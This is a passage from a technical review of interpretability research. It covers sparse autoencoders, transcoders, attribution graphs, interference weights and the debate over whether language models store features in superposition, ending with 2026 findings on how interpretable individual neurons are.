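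They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token on all of these models. For each of 100 latents from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. Reconstruction quality was also often similar for trained and random networks.

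One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and random layers preserve this sparsity. If a vector is a sparse sum a = Df, multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wa = (WD)f, which has the same sparse coefficients f but different directions. Heap and colleagues' experiments suggest that small random networks may even make their inputs look sparser. An SAE could then find clear latents that did not result from training the network. Another team had found that SAEs did much better on trained chess-playing transformers than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

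The latents themselves did differ between trained and random networks. As in the shuffled-weights control of 2023, many of the random networks' latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The variety of tokens that latents responded to increased in later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that average explanation scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features. SAEs may still find more in a trained model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of random seeds, which did separate a trained GPT-2 from a random one, suggests that they do.

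### Comparisons with simple classifiers

Another way to test SAEs is to see whether they help with a task people care about for other reasons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose classification in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline came from a front page, and trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activation vector for the last token of each text.

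For the SAE version, they ran the vector through a Gemma Scope SAE, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and fitted a simple classifier to those. They compared it with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activation vector. They chose between methods as a practitioner would, by taking the one that did best on separate validation data, and tested whether adding SAEs to the options improved the final result. Picking the best of many SAEs on the test data would have favoured SAEs.

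With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs did not improve average performance in any of these settings. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

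Irrelevant latents were part of the reason. One classifier for the phrase "living room" used a latent for mentions of living rooms but also one for objects in scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top-ranked one, performance on unfamiliar texts improved a little. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

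In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on other datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A linear classifier on the raw activation vectors reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents could, but they did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

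Sam Marks objected that this does not test whether SAEs decompose activation vectors well. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier that uses a few latents might not generalise better than one that uses the whole vector. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues themselves list another possibility, that Gemma has no simple concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find.

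In another experiment, to which Marks's objection does not apply, they trained an ordinary linear classifier on the SAE's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. The AUC was 0.002 lower than with the raw activation vectors on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The Gemma Scope SAE had therefore lost information that the classifier needed, and tests on familiar prompts hardly showed the loss.

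SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. A latent for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing this difference probably helped the linear classifier too, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at the texts a linear classifier responded to most strongly.

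### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the two-number example, an SAE that drops the second number makes an error that is a linear function of the activation vector. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this pattern in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear formula on 150,000 tokens to predict the error vector from the activation vector, then tested it on another 97,000. It explained 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A similar formula explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

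The errors are more predictable than random noise would be, which suggests that SAEs miss whole groups of directions. Engels and colleagues checked that shrinkage was not the main cause. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

With the number of active latents fixed, the part of the error that the formula could not predict hardly changed with dictionary size in the middle layers. If that trend continues, a wider dictionary will not remove this part of the error. New SAEs reconstructed it less well than the predictable part, and the latents they learned from it were harder to interpret. Yet both parts increased the language model's loss in proportion to their size, so we can't dismiss the unpredictable part as harmless noise.

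Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute over how harmful the errors are. Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors increased the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. The original comparison probably made SAE errors look worse because many random directions hardly matter to the network. The later result does not explain what the missing directions do, and *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* notes that newer SAE designs have made no progress on this question.

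### The evidence from steering and ablation

The best defence of SAEs is that interventions, such as steering Sonnet, link latents to behaviour. These results show that a direction affects the model's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about what a latent does in the computation. Hu and colleagues point out that the rest of a network reacts to an intervention. For example, when researchers remove an attention head, later components can partly compensate. Neuroscientists have found the same problem in zebra finches, which stop singing normally when experimenters suddenly silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it.

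Steering and removal can also give opposite results. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Bal trained SAEs on a toy network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal counted a feature as found if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's was at least 0.9. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a poorly trained one, this was true of 17.

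Some of these failures involve two features that the network stores in opposite directions. A single latent then matches both features apart from the sign, but it can fire for only one of them. A researcher could still steer either feature reliably by pushing the activation vector along the latent's direction or against it, even though the latent is useless for detecting one of them. Counting only matches with the correct sign would avoid this particular mistake.

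Korznikov and colleagues used an editing test that copies selected latent values from a token such as "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Trained SAEs scored about 0.72–0.74, and SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57–0.62, so learning the directions helps, but much of the score doesn't depend on it. The test also learns which latents to copy, so it can probably build a useful edit from many random directions.

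Explaining a computation also requires predicting what several latents do together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports that adding up the effects of single latents poorly predicted the effect of steering them together. On a test of general knowledge, including the effects of pairs cut the estimated error from 0.64 to 0.39. The paper also compares six SAEs for the same site in Gemma 3 1B on three simple behaviours. The degree to which effects failed to add up had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with mistakes in predicting the sign of a combined effect. The share of variance unexplained had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with these mistakes, so reconstruction quality did not help predict them.

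### Transcoders

Transcoders change what the sparse layer has to reproduce. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced them for circuit analysis because SAE latents are hard to follow through an MLP layer. Each latent typically combines a great many neurons, and every neuron has its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. With an L1 penalty, its loss is

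L = ‖MLP(a) − (Df + c)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where a is the MLP layer's input and the encoder computes the latents f from it. If the layer in the two-number example were an MLP, a transcoder would have to reproduce the "yes" or "no" and would have no reason to keep the first number.

Transcoders also make connections between layers easier to calculate. If latent i writes along direction dᵢ and a later latent j reads along direction eⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j is

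fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ),

leaving aside attention and the model's rescaling of its activation vectors. With an activity of 3 and a dot product of 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. The activity depends on the input, but the dot product is the same for every text, so it acts as a weight between the two latents. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

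Using a transcoder replaces the assumption that copying a vector is enough with the assumption that a sparse layer with the same outputs as the original works in the same way. This may be false even if the outputs match perfectly. The squared error also still gives more weight to directions with high variance, now in the layer's output.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the approach to a whole network. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several later layers, to replace the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model. They then drew a separate attribution graph for each prompt, showing how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the answer. To make these contributions add up, they fixed the attention patterns at the values the model computed for that prompt. The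 graph therefore cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

The transcoder's outputs are not exact, and small errors could build up over 18 layers. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the version of the model used for a single prompt adds the missing part back at each layer. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for drawing the graphs, represents these errors as separate nodes alongside latents and input tokens. If a later latent receives 1.5 from known latents and 0.5 from an error node, a quarter of its input is unexplained.

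Adding the errors back guarantees that the replacement gives the same answer as the original model on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Researchers have to test the graph by changing latents in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions.

These tests are important because a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps in the model's computation. Suppose a model's first MLP layer reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", and its second reads "Texas" and writes "Austin". The transcoder could use a single latent for "Dallas" that writes "Texas" into the first layer's output and "Austin" into the second's. This reproduces both outputs with one active latent instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But if we erased "Texas" between the layers, the model would no longer produce "Austin", while the graph predicts that it still would.

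*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a toy model whose true steps are known, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. Ordinary transcoders cannot take this shortcut, because each of their latents writes to only one layer. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the two kinds of transcoder sometimes give very different accounts of the same behaviour.

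### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To describe what a network does on every input, researchers would need to read the weights between all latents, whether or not they are active. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that superposition makes this difficult even if the dictionary is correct, though it describes itself as very preliminary.

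They start from the toy network of 2022 and combine its two steps into one:

x′ = ReLU(Ux + b), with U = WᵀW.

U contains the effective weight from each feature to every feature, including itself. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. A network with three dimensions would use weights of 1 and 0. Olah and colleagues call the −0.5 weights interference weights, because they exist only because three features have to share two dimensions. They also consider a different definition, under which a weight is real if setting it to zero raises the loss, and interference if doing so leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

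Two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions were trained from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The output effects of the two Arabic latents from 2023 had shown the same pattern.

In that network, ignoring small weights would solve most of the problem. But the base64 latent from 2023 had real and apparently accidental effects of similar size, so Olah and colleagues built a harder case. They trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to compute ReLU(Ax + v), where A mixes features within groups and v is constant. Real weights and interference weights now overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

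A rough calculation suggests this could be a serious problem in a large model. The dot product of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03, and it exceeds 0.1 for about one pair in 640. If a latent could connect to 10 million others with random directions, about 16,000 of those connections would be larger than 0.1 by chance, and a real connection of that size would be hard to find among them.

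Testing every weight by its effect on the loss would take too much computation, because 10 million latents form 10¹⁴ pairs. An attribution graph largely avoids the problem. If 100 latents are active in each of two layers, there are only 10,000 connections between them to consider. Avoiding interference weights was a main reason Anthropic developed these graphs. To describe the whole network, Olah and colleagues tested less compute-intensive ways of picking out the real weights, such as by a connection's average contribution or how often it has an effect. They found the results promising when they measured how much of the useful weights' effect a method kept, rather than how many useful weights it found.

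Researchers might also leave interference weights out of their explanations. These weights are noise with respect to training, and Olah and colleagues think it likely that safety researchers can mostly ignore them. But the network uses them when it runs, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples. An explanation without them would describe an idealized version of the network, and nobody has shown that this version behaves like the real one in the cases that matter for safety.

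### Decomposing the weights

If the difficulty lies in the weights, researchers could try to decompose them directly. Dan Braun and colleagues' Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition searches for parts that add up to the network's weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input. It doesn't need a dictionary of activation directions, so it drops the assumption that such directions are the units of computation. It still assumes a form of sparsity, and that the weights are a sum of separate mechanisms.

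Olah and colleagues earlier made the same assumption but now doubt that it always holds. Suppose a network has to double two features but has only one dimension for them. It can store them in opposite directions, as x₁ − x₂, and multiply the result by 2. The shared weight is 2, the same weight each feature would need alone, rather than the sum of the two separate weights, which is 4.

In this case one could treat the shared weight as a single part. But when the directions are not exactly opposite, features may only partly share a weight and need different values for it. Olah and colleagues suspect that the shared weight is then often closer to the larger of the two values than to their sum. If so, methods that split the weights into a sum would misdescribe the mechanisms. Compressed sensing, which they had considered for separating real weights from interference, would have the same problem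 because it also requires the compression to be linear.

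## Whether the sequence tested superposition itself

Researchers developed SAEs, transcoders and attribution graphs largely because they believed that language models store features in superposition. Templeton and colleagues, for example, started from that hypothesis in their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE studies provide plenty of evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but they tested only indirectly the separate claim that a language model, like the toy networks, represents more features than it has dimensions.

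### Interpretable latents without superposition

Suppose a layer with six dimensions represents three colours and three shapes without superposition, each on its own orthogonal axis. Every input contains one coloured shape. An SAE with nine latents can learn one latent for each combination, such as "blue square". It then reconstructs every vector perfectly, with a lower L1 penalty than if it used separate colour and shape latents. The directions for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a dot product of 0.5. A researcher who saw only these nine clear latents, with overlapping directions in six dimensions, might wrongly conclude that the layer uses superposition.

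Interpretable latents can have causes other than superposition. An SAE can split a single continuous curve into as many latents as its dictionary allows. Text is itself sparse, which may be why Heap and colleagues found interpretable latents even in networks with random weights.

The main evidence for the toy model in 2022, polysemantic neurons, is also ambiguous. Cross-entropy training can produce such neurons without superposition, and Lecomte describes how they can arise by accident even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia models, but that small combinations of these neurons identified concepts cleanly. This fits superposition, but it also fits orthogonal features that don't line up with individual neurons.

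Interference would be more direct evidence of superposition. The two Arabic latents from 2023 had noisy effects on the output. These could come from accidental overlaps between directions, but also from errors in the two SAEs.

### The strong superposition hypothesis

In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called it an important open question whether there was evidence for a "strong superposition hypothesis" or whether features were "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". Elhage and colleagues had described the toy network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If the strong hypothesis extends this picture to language models, each model has one correct list of features, regardless of the tool researchers use to find it. If features are only a useful abstraction, several lists may be equally good.

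The team's experiments with handwritten digits illustrate the difficulty. The latents for different ways of drawing a digit fit the toy theory because they rarely interfere, since each image shows only one digit. But accurate reconstruction required either many active latents per image or about as many latents as the data set had images. A dictionary that large could, in the extreme case, have one latent per image, and would then describe the data instead of the network.

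Later comparisons of SAEs trained with different random seeds and dictionary sizes made the strong hypothesis harder to defend, although there could be a correct list of features that SAEs fail to find. Anthropic also asked other researchers to build a toy model that resembles part of a language model and demonstrably learns to represent information without superposition. Such a model would provide a rival hypothesis, without which it is hard to say which SAE results would count against superposition.

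### What the toy theory predicts

| Prediction of the toy theory | Evidence from real networks |
|---|---|
| Directions overlap, and less so in wider networks | Measured for tokens in the output layer |
| Common, important features get their own dimension, while rare ones share or disappear | No direct measurement, because nobody has a list of features with their frequency and importance |
| Superposition appears and disappears abruptly | Known only from toy networks |
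| Features form polygons and polyhedra | Known only from toy networks |
| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | Indirect evidence from neurons, which does not clearly support it |

Templeton and colleagues found a link between a concept's frequency and its chance of getting a latent. This does not test the second prediction, because the link describes the SAE and not Sonnet.

The geometry has appeared in a second artificial setting. Anthropic's team trained a model to compress five attention heads into two, where each of the five had its own sparse attention pattern. The arrangement of the five heads strongly resembled the shapes found in the 2022 toy models. When the heads' output weights were dense instead of sparse, signs of superposition mostly disappeared.

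The circles that weekdays and months form in language models resemble the toy polygons but probably have a different cause. The features in a toy pentagon are interchangeable, so any order works equally well, whereas the weekdays appear in calendar order. Their positions reflect how the days are related, which the toy theory does not cover.

### Token vectors and scaling laws

Tokens are an exception to the problem of unknown features. A language model's output layer has one vector for each token in its vocabulary, so researchers can measure how much these vectors overlap without an SAE. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) used such measurements to connect superposition with neural scaling laws, which describe the regular fall in a model's loss as its size increases.

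They started with a toy network similar to the one of 2022. In what they call weak superposition, the network represents the most frequent features without interference and drops the rest. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. If a network with m dimensions keeps the m most common features, the loss comes from the others and is roughly proportional to

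Σᵢ₌ₘ₊₁ i^(−α) ≈ m^(1−α)/(α − 1).

How the loss scales with width depends on the data. Doubling the width divides the loss by 1.41 when α = 1.5 and by 2 when α = 2.

In strong superposition, the network represents all the features with overlapping directions. The term describes a state of a network, not Anthropic's strong superposition hypothesis. In a network of width m, the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so its squared dot product with a random direction averages 1/m. If squared overlaps determine the loss, doubling the width halves the loss, whatever the exact feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues found exponents close to 1 in this regime, which agrees with the p²n/m formula that Cowsik and colleagues derived for sparse features.

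They then examined four families of open language models and found that the loss and the squared overlaps between token vectors both fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width. They concluded that these models are in the strong superposition regime.

For tokens, some overlap is inevitable. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared dot product between different vectors cannot be lower than

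(n − m)/(m(n − 1)),

which is 0.00128 here. Random directions give 1/768, or 0.00130. The existence of overlaps is thus a consequence of the vocabulary's size. The informative part of the result is that the models represent the whole vocabulary and that the overlaps shrink with width at the rate expected of well-spread directions.

This is the best measurement of superposition in real language models so far, but it covers only the output layer, where the model has to give every token a score. A model doesn't have to represent every concept in its middle layers. The match in the loss is weaker evidence than the match in the overlaps, because weak superposition with α near 2 would give a similar exponent, and researchers have also explained scaling laws without superposition, for example through better function approximation in larger models.

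### A second look at the image model

Nick Cammarata, who helped introduce the original examples of superposition in image models, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread them. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. Pool-table corners and the fronts of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. These further cases matter because one can invent a common theme for almost any two things.

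In another example, a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons in a way that let later neurons recover it. When Cammarata re-examined it, he found that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. If a shortage of neurons had caused the polysemanticity, these changes should not have removed it.

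Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which comes close to testing the toy theory in a real network. The theory predicts that more unrelated features share each neuron when there are fewer neurons. Instead, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car that larger networks divide among several. This is good evidence against superposition as the cause of polysemantic neurons in this family of image models, but it does not rule out overlapping directions that people miss when they inspect one neuron at a time.

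He proposes that the neurons that do respond to several things develop through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect more related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This process groups related features, whereas superposition would group unrelated ones because they rarely occur at the same time.

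### How clean are a language model's neurons?

Cammarata's estimate of 90% for the open model Qwen3-32B counts neuron poles, meaning that it treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two units. Neurons in such models differ from the ReLU neurons described at the beginning. Each takes two readings of the residual stream, g and u, and has the activity

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)).

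With g = 2 and u = −1.5, this is 1.76 × (−1.5) = −2.64, so a neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Of the remaining poles, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles separately makes the estimate a weaker challenge to the toy theory than it appears. The simplest form of superposition in the toy model stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension. A neuron with two unrelated but individually clear poles would be an example of this, yet it would count as two clean units. The 90% figure does not measure how often a neuron's two poles are related.

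The percentage also depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single meaning. Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, notes that the 1.7% from OpenAI's 2023 project and the new 90% are not directly comparable. The two figures use different criteria, and the new one comes from a much newer model than GPT-2.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They looked at which earlier components drive a neuron and which later components use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were still polysemantic.

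AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A model that read a description could distinguish text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulated activity, based on the description, repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. This applies to strong activity only.
- Using the descriptions, the agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

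These tests partly address the worry that a clever observer can always find a theme, since a wrong theme should fail on new text. But random text is an easy comparison because it rarely contains near misses, such as text on a closely related subject that should leave the neuron inactive.

They also set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, which increased the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each model needed. In all four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

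| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A prediction is hard to explain if the model uses 286,000 neurons for one token, even if each neuron is perfectly clear. The replication also found that the original 7.8% leaves out a group of neurons active for every token. With these included, the same model needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within the limit. inneratom-ai planned a separate test of the 90% estimate but had not published it by late November 2026.

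The same study complicates the prediction about mixture-of-experts models. Their expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. Cammarata found neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly equally clear.

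According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The companion paper's measurements partly address Potts's criticism. Hilton's objection is about how much of a whole network researchers can explain, and clear descriptions of individual neurons don't settle that.

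### What a neuron writes

A neuron may fire on unrelated texts and still have a single effect. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron that is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. The automatic description of its inputs does not mention the name.

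Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an Anthropic method that estimates the average effect, over many texts, of a change in the residual stream on the model's eventual output. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes one objection to studying neurons. They confirmed another objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

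That a neuron rarely writes two unrelated concepts at once is only weak evidence against superposition. In the toy theory, features that share a neuron are sparse, so they should rarely be present together. The John neuron is better evidence for the alternative, because its different inputs lead to the same output.

The result also depends on the J-lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some text positions add a lot of noise to the lens's averages, and that an improved version of the lens identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

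In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. SAEs had also done worse than simple classifiers on similar detection tasks, so neurons share that weakness but do not require a dictionary.

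### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

The 2026 results concern MLP neurons, which have a preferred set of axes. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so readable neurons would not make the residual stream's individual entries readable.

If anything, clean neurons make superposition in the residual stream more likely. Each neuron writes along one fixed direction. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, and its stream has 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons per dimension. Even if only one neuron in fifty had a meaning of its own, the stream would receive more than two features per dimension, and their directions could not all be at right angles.

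These features may not be sparse enough for the toy model. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, but its stream has only 5,376 dimensions, so no later layer could recover a separate value for each neuron. Either later layers can read only the strongest outputs, or they treat the combined output of many neurons as a single feature. In the second case, the neurons would not be the stream's features, even if each one had a clear meaning.

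The J-lens provides some evidence about the stream without using an SAE. Mowshowitz's *No Space Like J-Space* describes the Anthropic study that introduced it. At every layer, the lens yields more directions than there are dimensions, and typically only about 25 are strongly active at a time. When the researchers swapped the directions for France and China, the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed. These results fit sparse features with overlapping directions. But the lens reads the stream in terms of vocabulary tokens, so the large number of directions partly reflects the size of the vocabulary. The researchers also defined the space they studied as sparse, non-negative combinations of those directions, and sparsity and non-negativity are both assumptions of the toy model. Removing this space left most of the model's abilities intact, so much of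 the stream's content lies outside it.

If the findings about neurons hold, they matter most for the study of the one-layer transformer, in which Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on an MLP layer because its neurons seemed unreadable. The new results come from much larger models, so they do not overturn the low ratings of those neurons. They do suggest that researchers moving to larger models could have used better descriptions of neurons instead of a dictionary. The toy experiments with absolute values, which were meant to explain polysemantic neurons, would then describe something rare in modern networks.

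The SAEs for Sonnet and GPT-4 are less affected, because they describe the residual stream, where researchers still need some way to choose directions. The neurons' output directions are now a candidate, and comparing them with the latents of a residual-stream SAE would test both. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLP layers already fairly sparse and tractable, but thinks the residual stream requires methods that look for multidimensional subspaces.
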